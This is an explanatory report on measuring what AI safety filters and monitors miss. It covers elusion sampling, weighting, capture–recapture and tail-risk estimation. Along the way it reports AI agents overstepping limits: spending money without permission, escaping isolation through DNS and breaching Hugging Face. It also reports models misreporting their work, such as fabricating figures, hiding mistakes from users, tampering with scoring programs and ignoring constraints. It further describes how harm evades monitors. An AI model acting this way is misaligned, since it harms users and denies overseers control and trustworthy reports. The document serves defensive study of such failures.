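A classifier learns whatever separates the dangerous examples from the harmless ones in its training data, which may not be the danger itself. Bajwa and Poesio cite earlier work in which probes trained to recognise true statements failed on simple negations. They tried to avoid a similar shortcut when they trained a probe to detect sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, the model agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that only detected agreement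 would misclassify them.

Deployment logs also often differ from training examples in length. Suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens, and each dangerous token scores +5 while the rest score −1. In a 400-token training example with 200 dangerous tokens, the average is +2, which the logistic formula turns into a score of 0.88. If the same 200 tokens occur in a 20,000-token agent run, the average is −0.94 and the score is 0.28, so an ordinary threshold would miss them. Attention probes can reduce this problem if the weights they learned on short texts still work on long ones.

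Format also affects the average. In the high-stakes training examples that Bajwa and Poesio used, 53% of the tokens were formatting markers. These were identical in dangerous and harmless examples and diluted the signal, so the researchers excluded them. They trained the probe on single messages written by GPT-4o and tested it on 2,984 real conversations with several turns, which is a much better check than testing on more synthetic messages. But GPT-4o also labeled the real conversations. If it wrongly labels some kind of situation low-stakes, the same mistake may be in both the training data and the test, and the probe will be marked correct for repeating it.

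Language can cause systematic misses too. The evidence comes from Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a tool Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Claude summarises each conversation, and the software groups similar summaries using embeddings. Claude then describes each group, and analysts see only the descriptions and total counts.

The groups that looked harmful in Clio broadly matched the conversations that Anthropic's existing safety classifiers had flagged. However, the classifiers sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked Claude to translate it, and Clio found those conversations. The classifiers also flagged some harmless conversations, such as those in which job applicants had pasted in their own CVs, which contain personal information.

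A comparison like this works because the two methods use different evidence. A classifier assesses each translation separately, whereas an analyst using Clio can see that a whole group of translations contains the same kind of material. But Clio discards very small groups to protect privacy. An analyst can therefore use it to find common types of conversation that a filter misses, but a single catastrophic episode would not form its own group.

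### Harm spread over several requests

Some harm is visible only across several episodes. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Either question alone could come from a student or a network administrator.

A filter that scores each conversation separately misses this pattern because no single conversation is strong enough evidence of an attack. Suppose one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and attackers are 20 times as likely as other users to ask each of three questions. A user who asks one of them has about a 0.2% chance of being an attacker. If the questions are otherwise independent, the chance rises to about 4% for a user who asks two and 44% for a user who asks all three. If each question came in a different conversation,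 a filter with a 10% threshold would flag the three conversations if it scored them together, but none of them separately.

The filter can add up this evidence only if it can link the conversations. Attackers can make that difficult by using several accounts or by spreading their questions over more time than the developer keeps its logs. In 2024, Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the accounts used prompts with a similar structure.

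In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing for customers with Zero Data Retention, and was then testing it with early customers. OpenAI had previously checked each of these customers' interactions separately. The new system uses automated software to look for patterns across related interactions, and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any risk it finds. The content stays on the customer's own computers, or on OpenAI's in encrypted form with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI says its staff can't see the content even when the software has flagged it.

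This system could help stop attacks, but it would contribute little to a test set. OpenAI could count the alerts, but without the text it couldn't confirm them or replay the episodes. Customers may choose to share the text, for instance to appeal a decision or help investigate confirmed abuse. A customer has good reason to share a wrongly flagged conversation but may prefer not to share one in which its staff misused the model, so the shared cases could contain a higher proportion of false alarms than the alerts as a whole.

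A single agent run can also be long enough to hide a harmful pattern. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it had begun monitoring an agent's full sequence of actions instead of judging each step in isolation. Stephen Casper, a public policy researcher at Harvard, told Scientific American that this kind of oversight should be standard. But according to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's investigating agent, which can read a run's whole history, currently starts only when a reviewer model flags something in the recent activity. A harmful plan spread thinly over many context windows might never trigger an investigation.

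Harm can also involve several agents. OpenAI's models used an internal software repository called Artifactory as a message board, where agents in separate training runs exchanged notes and requests. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports OpenAI's concern that such contact undermines the assumption that its training and evaluation examples are independent. The sampling formulas for rare events make the same assumption, but if 50 agents take part in one attack, their 50 records are evidence of only one event. A filter that scores each record separately may also give most of them low scores.

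### How OpenAI's reported incidents came to light

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misaligned behaviour. Most occurred in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The table gives the delay for four incidents, using dates from Mediafax, Forlini and Diario TI.

| What the model did | When it happened | When OpenAI discovered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
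| Used an exposed API key and made up earnings figures | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days |
| Spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | September | More than two months |
| Wrote instructions to itself to ignore its constraints | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days |
| Reached the internet from an isolated training environment through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses | September | September | 15 minutes |

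A monitor caught the DNS case, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation. The other three incidents happened before OpenAI finished extending its monitoring, which suggests that coverage makes a large difference. But a monitor's successes are easier to count than its misses, because a failure that the new system missed in September might go unnoticed for months.

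Staff discovered some of the earlier cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May as the discovery date for three of the six cases that OpenAI published in September. The shared date suggests that a single investigation found all three, rather than three separate alerts. It also roughly fits Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reports that about a month before 27 June, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and accessing the internet without permission.

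On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool also raised an alert. The responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. By then, two groups of people had seen warning signs, and better recall in the automated stages would not have changed the on-call staff's decision.

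OpenAI did not notice the breach as it happened, though accounts differ on when it found out. Fortune (2026) reports that the company didn't know until a week afterwards, while Martin writes that Hugging Face informed it weeks later. OpenAI later asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore concentrates on the attack, and the missed warnings in May and June fall outside its dates.

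Outsiders brought other cases to public attention. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted DSEwiki pages from the site's edit history. Global News reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Outsiders can discover only incidents that affect systems they can see, so they could find 17,000 posts on a public wiki but had no way to find a false figure in a private conversation.

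Publication filters out more episodes. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any OpenAI employee can flag a case and ask for its disclosure, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. The company prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. The company also warns that the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs.

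Two of the September cases got one report each, although one behaviour was far more common than the other. The instructions to ignore constraints appeared in only 27 known summaries, and OpenAI calls the behaviour extremely rare. Instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct from the user appeared in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training. An outside researcher who built a test set from these publications would have varied failures, but the common ones would count no more than the rare ones.

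### What repeated use does

Developers use a filter repeatedly. They find failures, train the next model to avoid them, release it and search the new log. Suppose each round of fixes halves the number of overt failures in the invented log but leaves the number of inconspicuous ones unchanged. The filter still flags 75% of the overt failures and 5% of the inconspicuous ones.

| Fixes completed | Overt failures | Inconspicuous failures | Inconspicuous share | Failures flagged | Recall |
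|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% | 610 | 61% |
| One round | 400 | 200 | 33% | 310 | 52% |
| Two rounds | 200 | 200 | 50% | 160 | 40% |
| Three rounds | 100 | 200 | 67% | 85 | 28% |

After three rounds, flagged failures have fallen by 86%, from 610 to 85, but the true number has fallen by only 70%, from 1,000 to 300. The filter's recall has dropped from 61% to 28%, although the filter has not changed, because a larger share of the remaining failures are hard for it to detect. A developer that measured recall only once, before the first round, would still be using a figure more than double the true one. If the process continued indefinitely, the filter would flag 10 failures while 200 remained.

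The reviewers' job also gets harder, because if the filter keeps flagging about 9,390 harmless episodes, the share of flagged episodes that are real failures falls from one in 16 to one in 111. The developer might reasonably conclude that the search is no longer worth continuing at the same scale, and raise the threshold or assign fewer reviewers. By then, two-thirds of the remaining failures would be the inconspicuous ones.

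The assumption that fixes never affect inconspicuous failures is pessimistic. A model that learns not to lie in obvious ways may become more honest in general, and developers can also make progress on an inconspicuous failure once they know to look for it. Instructions to hide mistakes fell from 2.15% of monitored summaries in GPT-5.6 Sol's training to 0.27% in GPT-6 Astra's, although these figures count only the instructions that OpenAI's monitoring detected.

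Training can also make inconspicuous failures more common. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely next time. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. Suppose inconspicuous failures grew by 25% in each round. After three rounds there would be about 391 inconspicuous failures and 100 overt ones, so the true total would have fallen by 51%. Flagged failures would still have fallen by about 85%, almost the same as in the earlier case, so the developer couldn't use the number of flags to tell the two cases apart.

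Developers may also retrain the filter on the episodes that reviewers have confirmed. In the first round, these include 600 overt failures and 10 inconspicuous ones. The old filter missed the other 190 inconspicuous failures, and the developer may label them harmless along with the rest of the unflagged episodes. This mislabelling does little damage by itself, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged episodes would contain only about 0.2 inconspicuous failures on average. The bigger problem is that the new filter has only 10 confirmed examples from which to learn what an inconspicuous failure looks like.

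*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of this in judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Researchers can check whether a released defendant failed to return to court, but they can't know what a jailed defendant would have done. The judges' decisions therefore determine which outcomes researchers can use to evaluate an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will return. Judges may also respond to things the files don't record, such as a defendant's manner in court, so jailed and released defendants may differ even when their files look the same.

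A deployment log is easier to work with in that someone can read an unflagged episode and supply the missing label, if the developer still has the episode. If software selected the episodes, the developer also has the text and score that determined each selection. The developer lacks this information when an employee happened to notice the episode. A request that a safeguard blocked is more like the jailed defendant's case because the model never responded, although the developer can replay the request. An exchange under Zero Data Retention can't be labeled or replayed because the developer doesn't keep it.

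## Estimating what was missed and correcting for it

The developer of the invented log knows about the 610 failures that reviewers confirmed but not the other 390, so it can't tell whether the filter's recall is 61% or 6%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no calculation based only on the flagged episodes can put a useful limit on the number of missed failures. They compare two possible situations in which the flagged episodes are the same, but in one of them every unflagged episode is dangerous. Someone who reads only the flagged episodes can't tell which situation applies, so the developer needs evidence from outside them.

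### Reading a random sample of unflagged episodes

Lawyers face the same problem when they use software to search a company's files for documents that the other side in a lawsuit is entitled to see. To check the search, they read a random sample of the documents that the software passed over. They call this an elusion test, and ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* describes it as joining or even displacing older checks. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. For a deployment log, that becomes

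elusion = missed failures / unflagged episodes

If the log has U unflagged episodes, and a random sample of n of them contains k failures, the estimates are

missed failures ≈ U × k / n

recall ≈ failures found / (failures found + missed failures)

A court document published by FindLaw describes a company that read 2,397 of 590,706 such documents and found two relevant ones. The formula gives about 493 missed documents, but with only two finds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 1,780.

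Dangerous episodes are far rarer than that. In the invented log, 390 failures lie among 9.99 million unflagged episodes, or one in about 25,600. A sample of 10,000 contains 0.39 failures on average and none 68% of the time, in which case the formula gives a recall of 100%. If the sample contains one, the developer estimates 999 missed failures and a recall of 38%. No sample can give an estimate near the true recall of 61%. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that errors in single-number estimates are particularly serious when the pool is large and few of its items are relevant.

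A confidence limit is more informative. By the rule of three, if a sample of 10,000 episodes contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on elusion is about 0.03%, or about 3,000 missed failures in the whole log. Recall could therefore be as low as 17% (610/(610 + 3,000)).

Statisticians sometimes add a small amount to a count to avoid a zero. Williams and colleagues use (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K cases in N conversations, so that they can still calculate ratios when K is zero. In that case, the estimate depends only on the added ½ and the sample size. Here, the rule would give about 500 missed failures and a recall of 55%, which is close to the truth, but a sample of 1,000 with no failures would give about 5,000 and 11%.

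The only real remedy is a larger sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid test that can rule out m missed failures needs on the order of U/m unflagged episodes, even if the tester uses each result to choose the next episode. To show that recall is at least 50%, the developer would have to read about 49,000 unflagged episodes and find no failures. A sample of that size would contain about two failures on average and would contain none only 15% of the time. Estimating the number of missed failures to within 20% requires finding about 100 of them, according to a rule that Liu (2019) gives for YouTube videos in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*. The developer would have to read 2.6 million unflagged episodes to find that many.

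No company could pay people to do that, but a model could read a sample of this kind. OpenAI passes a random 5% of traffic to its reviewer model despite low probe scores, which is in effect a continuous elusion test. In the invented log, this sample would contain about 20 of the 390 missed failures, but it would reveal only those that the reviewer model detected.

The elusion rate can also be low when the filter misses a large share of failures. The developer could truthfully report that 99.996% of unflagged episodes are harmless, although the filter missed 39% of all failures. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a similar example, in which 1% of all items are relevant and a test shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of the whole collection, yet recall might be only 50%.

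Mistakes by the reviewers of the flagged episodes can also make recall look too high, because an elusion sample doesn't include those episodes. If the reviewers wrongly rejected 61 of the 610 flagged failures, the developer would have 549 confirmed failures. Even if it knew that the filter had missed exactly 390, it would calculate a recall of 549/939, or 58%, when the filter and reviewers together had found only 549 of 1,000, or 55%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling from the reviewed documents as well.

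Any failure in the sample would be valuable for training the filter, because the filter missed it. But a developer that retrains the filter on that failure needs a new sample to test the new version.

### Sampling unevenly and weighting the results

An elusion test gives an episode just below the threshold the same chance of review as one with the lowest score in the log. The developer can instead concentrate on the more suspicious episodes, as long as it records each episode's inclusion probability, π, and corrects for it. The standard correction is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

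estimated number of failures = Σ 1/π

The estimate adds up 1/π for every failure in the sample, where π is that failure's probability of being selected. A failure with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20, because about 19 others like it were left out. The estimate is right on average because each failure contributes 1/π in a fraction π of possible samples, which averages to 1.

Suppose the developer divides the invented log into three groups by filter score:

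| Group | Episodes | Failures | Share reviewed | Episodes reviewed | Expected finds | Weight per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 610 | 100% | 10,000 | 610 | 1 |
| Next highest | 100,000 | 200 | 5% | 5,000 | 10 | 20 |
| The rest | 9,890,000 | 190 | 0.1% | 9,890 | 0.19 | 1,000 |

If the middle group yields the expected 10 failures, the first two groups give an estimate of 610 + 200 = 810. About 83% of the time, the last group yields no failures and the estimate stays at 810. About 16% of the time, it yields one failure and the estimate rises to 1,810. The average over many samples is the correct 1,000, but the developer draws only one sample.

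The standard error of this estimate is about 440, a modest improvement on the 630 or so from a uniform sample of the same size (24,890 episodes). Nearly all the remaining error comes from the last group. The uneven sample also yields about 620 failures to study, compared with two or three from the uniform one.

The usual confidence interval formula makes matters worse. If no failures are found in the last group, the formula assigns that group no uncertainty and gives an interval of about 690 to 930, which excludes the true number. But 9,890 clean episodes are compatible with up to about 3,000 failures in that group. Liu describes the same problem at YouTube, where sampling fewer low-scoring videos leaves even fewer violations for calculating the error. YouTube uses an interval designed for small counts in separate groups.

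Liu also derives the most efficient way to divide the work. The chance of reviewing an item should be proportional to the square root of the share of items with that score that are violations. In the invented log, this rule would move most of the reviewing to the last group:

| Group | Reviewed in the first design | Reviewed under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | about 1,220 |
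| Next highest | 5,000 | about 2,210 |
| The rest | 9,890 | about 21,450 |

The standard error falls from 440 to about 320 for the same amount of reading, but the reviewers find about 79 failures instead of 620. A developer that wants test cases should read the top of the ranking, and one that wants to estimate how many failures exist should spend most of its time near the bottom.

The square-root rule requires the developer to know roughly how common failures are at each score. Liu warns that past samples often contain no violations among low-scoring items. A developer that assumed the rate there was zero would stop sampling those items and never discover the mistake. Drawing part of the sample uniformly avoids this. If a tenth of the sample is drawn uniformly, no detected failure can count for more than ten times what it would in a uniform sample of the same size.

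### A platform's published method

Pinterest uses this approach to measure the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which had run daily for more than a year. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

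where ν and γ control how much the views and the score matter, and ε is a small constant. If both exponents are 1, an item with a risk score of 0.9 is about 90 times as likely to enter the sample as an equally popular item with a score of 0.01. If both turn out to break the rules, the first counts about a ninetieth as much as the second. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of its labels.

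In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in these areas and can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%. It keeps the underlying rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the method would work for something as rare as the failures in the invented log. Dobi and colleagues say that daily intervals are still wide for very rare violations, and that a few heavily weighted items can move the estimate. Meta's *Prevalence metric* describes a simpler version for Facebook and Instagram, in which reviewers sample more views from places where violations are more common.

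Two details of Pinterest's system would be useful for AI logs. First, the software samples items as they arrive. It gives each item the number −ln(u)/w, where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and w is the weight from the formula above, and keeps the items with the smallest numbers. An AI developer could use this method to sample episodes before a short retention period ends. Second, Pinterest compares the estimates from the old and new risk scores whenever it updates the scoring model. A better score should narrow the interval without changing the estimate by more than sampling error, so a larger change would indicate a mistake.

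Weighting can't correct for episodes with no chance of selection. If a developer never stores a customer's traffic, the selection probability π for those episodes is zero and the weight 1/π is undefined.

Errors by the grader can also overwhelm the result. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, in which r is the share of true violations that the grader catches and f is the share of harmless items that it wrongly labels as violations:

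true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a grader with r = 90% and f = 0.1% labels a very large sample of unflagged episodes from the invented log. If the developer knows f exactly, the correction gives the correct number of missed failures, 390. If f is really 0.11% but the developer uses 0.1%, the correction gives about 1,500. Checking f to within a hundredth of a percentage point would require a very large set of reliable labels. Pinterest prefers to monitor the grader's error rates rather than build the correction into its main measure. For failures this rare, people would have to check every episode that the grader labels as dangerous.

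### Reweighting a mined test set

Weights can also correct the test results from the example in which a new model halves overt failures and triples inconspicuous ones. The mined set made the new model look better, although the two models failed equally often in deployment. The filter had caught 75% of the overt failures and 5% of the inconspicuous ones, so each overt test case should get a weight of 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 and each inconspicuous one a weight of 1/0.05 = 20.

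| | Overt | Inconspicuous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's failures on the test set | 120 | 2 | 122 |
| New model's failures on the test set | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| Old model's failures, weighted | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| New model's failures, weighted | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The false improvement disappears. However, the new model's 120 weighted inconspicuous failures come from only six test cases, so one different outcome would change its total by 10%.

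The 5% is also not a true inclusion probability, because a filter with a fixed threshold either flags a given episode or doesn't. Weighting the flagged failures by 20 therefore assumes that the 10 the filter caught are typical of the 190 it missed, but they may be the most obvious of the 200. A random sample of episodes from below the threshold doesn't need this assumption, because chance alone decides which failures enter it.

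Even perfect weights correct only for the filter. In the earlier formula for what a mined set measures, they cancel s(c), the chance that the filter flags a failure, but not old(c), the chance that the old model failed. To correct for old(c) too, the developer has to sample situations regardless of what the old model did.

### Comparing two detectors

Reading unflagged episodes is expensive, so a developer might use a second source of failures that it already has, such as user reports. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. The method, capture–recapture, uses the formula

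estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the two searches find and m is the number that both find.

Suppose users report 100 of the failures in the invented log, and the filter flagged 72 of them. The developer assumes the filter caught the same 72% of all failures, so the estimated total is 610 × 100 / 72, or about 847. The standard 95% interval is about 750 to 944, which excludes the true total of 1,000.

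The estimate is too low because the failures that users notice tend to be the ones that the filter notices too. The effect is clear if the developer separates the two kinds:

| Kind of failure | True number | Found by filter | Reported by users | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 800 | 600 | 96 | 72 | 800 |
| Inconspicuous | 200 | 10 | 4 | 0 | Undefined |
| All | 1,000 | 610 | 100 | 72 | 847 |

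The estimate is exact for overt failures because, in this example, the filter is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not a user reports it. For inconspicuous failures, the formula divides by zero. A common adjustment adds one to each count and subtracts one from the answer, which gives 11 × 5 / 1 − 1 = 54, about a quarter of the true number.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an exact expression for what two detectors miss together:

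share missed by both = (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂)

Here γ₁ is the first detector's recall, and γ₂ is the share of the first detector's misses that the second one catches. Users reported 28 of the filter's 390 misses, so γ₂ is 7.2%. The developer doesn't know how many failures the filter missed, so capture–recapture instead uses the share of the filter's finds that users also reported, 72/610 or 11.8%. The formula is correct only if those two percentages are equal.

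The estimate can also be too high if users mostly report failures that the filter missed, because the overlap is then small. An overlap of 40 instead of 72 would raise it to 1,525. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of violations on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Some people don't report content they were looking for, and someone who gets help with a crime from a chatbot has the same reason not to report it.

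The method works better when the two detectors use different evidence, such as when one reads an agent's conversation and the other looks for unusual connections in network logs. A third detector can help the developer model how the detectors overlap. But a failure that none of the detectors can catch doesn't affect the counts. When the same failures are easy for both detectors to catch, which is the more likely case, the developer should treat the estimate as a minimum.

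### Testing the filter on known failures

A developer can also collect episodes it already knows are dangerous, run the filter on them and count how many it flags. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute propose this for classifiers that look for intentional misbehaviour by AI agents. They consider precision laborious but straightforward to measure, because people can read everything the classifier flags. Recall is harder to measure, because the other 99.9% of episodes are too many for people to read.

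They therefore tested a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of known misbehaviour:

- **Behaviour that occurred without provocation.** These records came from METR, whose coding tests had caught agents tampering with the scoring program instead of solving the problem.
- **Behaviour provoked by a scenario.** Researchers had designed the situation to make a model misbehave, but the model chose its own actions.
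- **Staged behaviour.** The researchers told a model to carry out some sabotage and then removed that instruction from the record, so that the model appeared to have acted on its own.

At the institute's flag rate of 0.1%, recall ranged from 0% to 85%, depending on the set of examples. It was 7% for METR's cases of tampering and also very low for some staged sabotage of code and research in which the agent didn't openly discuss what it was doing. The strict threshold probably explains part of the low recall. The roughly 3,000 ordinary records included 26 known cases of tampering, so a threshold that flagged only three records could catch at most 12% of those cases.

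Precision was harder to estimate than the proposal suggests. At a looser threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary records, the researchers judged 6 of 25 flagged records to be misbehaviour, 5 to be false alarms and 14 to be ambiguous, so precision could be anywhere from 24% to 80%.

Known failures can correct the count if the developer measures recall separately for each kind:

estimated failures of one kind = failures of that kind found / recall for that kind

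With the correct recall figures, this gives 600/0.75 = 800 overt failures and 10/0.05 = 200 inconspicuous ones. But when recall is low, a small error in it changes the estimate a lot. If the developer tests 100 inconspicuous examples and the filter flags five, the 95% interval for recall is about 1.6% to 11.3%. The log could therefore contain from about 90 to 610 inconspicuous failures, even if the examples are perfectly realistic.

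The institute's researchers acknowledge that the examples may not be realistic. Staged records may differ from what a misaligned model would really do. Real records have a heavy selection bias, because people can collect only the misbehaviour that they or their monitors have spotted, and striking cases are more likely to spread online. If no one has noticed a type of misbehaviour, there are no real examples to use in testing for it.

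Suppose the developer of the invented log gets its known failures from another team whose filter has the same strengths and weaknesses. About 98% of the examples will be overt, and the measured recall will be 74%, compared with a true recall of 61%. Testing the filter on its own past finds would overstate recall even more, since it has already flagged every one of them. If the developer instead writes equal numbers of overt and inconspicuous examples, the measured recall will be 40%. The filter is the same in each case, so a recall figure means little unless the examples have the same mix of overt and inconspicuous failures as the log, and the developer doesn't yet know that mix.

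Testing a filter on known failures is still the easiest way to find a blind spot. If the filter catches none of 50 realistic examples of some kind of sabotage, it almost certainly misses most real cases too, and the developer can learn this in an afternoon. An elusion test might need hundreds of thousands of episodes to reveal the same weakness.

### Estimating failures too rare for any log

Some failures may never have happened in the stored traffic, but a developer can still estimate how likely they are by estimating how often a model would fail if it received the same prompt many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000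 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Ten thousand answers per prompt is too many for routine use, so the researchers use importance sampling. They draw answers from a less safe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and then correct for the change:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

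Here k is the number of answers, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write answer x, q(x) is the probability that the less safe model would write it, and h(x) is 1 if a judge model labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The developer can calculate p(x) and q(x) exactly by multiplying the probabilities each model assigns to the tokens in x.

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times and the less safe one does so half the time. Of 500 answers from the less safe model, about 250 will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the developer had drawn the 500 answers from the original model, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

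Angell and colleagues make the less safe model by steering the original one. They average its activations separately on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference, multiplied by some strength, to its activations as it writes. Strong steering makes harm common but produces answers the original model would hardly ever write, which makes the estimate unstable. They therefore blend the two models' predictions, or steer only the first part of each answer. They use a tenth of the requests to find the best settings.

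The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For a mined test case, a developer could use this method to compare the old and new models' chances of failure instead of recording a single pass or fail. That would help with failures that don't recur when the developer replays them.

The study also shows that the probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on wording. The researchers had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. A replayed episode tests only one wording, so a very low probability doesn't mean the model is safe when another user phrases the same request differently.

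Importance sampling can miss whole kinds of harmful answer, much as a filter can. Suppose the original model has two equally likely ways of answering a request harmfully, and the less safe model almost always uses one of them. A sample of 500 answers from the less safe model will probably contain only that kind, in which case the estimate will be half the true probability. The estimate will also look precise, because the sample contains no sign of the other kind.

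In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well various methods reproduce a small model's real rare outputs. They collected a billion responses of up to 50 tokens and chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, such as using profanity, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in ten. No method reproduced the real outputs faithfully with little compute. Steering and special prompts needed little compute, but their outputs stopped improving while still far from the real ones. Training a model on genuine rare outputs worked better, but the researchers first had to find those outputs by ordinary sampling, which these methods are supposed to avoid. The benchmark doesn't directly measure the error in estimated probabilities, but less faithful samples generally make importance sampling less reliable.

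Pernice and Aranguri blend Qwen 3 4B in varying proportions with a less safe version, whose tendency to refuse has been removed, instead of relying on the less safe version alone. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original model. For example, if compliance is 40% when the original model makes up 50% of the blend, 4% at 60% and 0.4% at 70%, it falls tenfold with each 10-point increase, so the forecast for the unblended original is 0.0004%.

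This method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling and beat importance sampling. But the test measured only whether the method could distinguish requests the model sometimes complied with from those it refused 100,000 times in a row, so the method could do well and still get the actual probabilities wrong. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight-line trend in the logarithm of the compliance rate is only an observed pattern, and it might not hold for other models or behaviours.

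Jones and colleagues extrapolate across prompts instead. If F(τ) is the share of prompts for which the chance of harm is at most τ, then

P(at least one of n prompts exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

If one prompt in 1,000 is above some danger level, 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one, and 10,000 almost certainly will. To forecast prompts more dangerous than any in the test, the researchers use extreme value theory, which predicts the largest values in a big sample from the pattern of large values in a smaller one. The sample of prompts has to resemble future use, so a change in how people use the model could make the forecast wrong. Because repeated sampling takes so much compute, the researchers often use the probability of one fixed harmful answer as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues' estimates could replace that stand-in.

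RareTrap, Eshra and colleagues' method, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model's answers exceed an extreme length limit, it starts with random prompts and keeps those that produce the longest 10% of answers. It then generates variations whose answers are at least as long, again keeps the top 10%, and so on. If a fifth of the answers exceed the limit after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The method needs as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. The researchers tried it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

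Eshra and colleagues build their prompts from random points in another model's list of tokens, so they don't present the results as estimates of how often anything happens in deployment. The method also requires a failure that comes in degrees, such as an answer becoming longer or more repetitive. Deleting a database is all-or-nothing, and 200 runs in which an agent didn't delete it may not show which ones came closest.

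Agent episodes are also the hardest case for importance sampling. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason before they reply. In a longer episode, the weights for each turn are multiplied together. If the less safe model is twice as likely as the original to produce each of its 20 turns, the episode's weight is about one in a million, and a few unusual runs can dominate the estimate. The developer must also simulate how users and tools would respond.

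The estimate also depends on the judge. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that the judge doesn't detect. If the judge misses the harm in an answer, h(x) is zero, and the answer adds nothing to the estimate however often the model would produce it.

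## Whether episodes a model conceals reach the test set

Very few of the episodes a model conceals reach the test set. When a model hides what it did, for instance by leaving a harmful action out of its report to the user, the episode can show up as a test failure only if the developer stores it, the filter flags it, the grader recognises the failure, and the failure happens again on replay. Each chance in this invented example applies to episodes that have met the earlier conditions.

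| Gate | Concealed failure | Overt failure |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stores the episode | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| The filter flags it | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| The grader recognises the failure | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| The failure recurs on replay | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All four | 0.0045 | 0.14 |

Slightly fewer than one in 200 concealed failures reach the test set, compared with about one in seven overt ones. Flagging has the most room for improvement. A filter that flagged every concealed failure would increase the number that reach the test set 20-fold, while perfect storage would increase it by only 11%.

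### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

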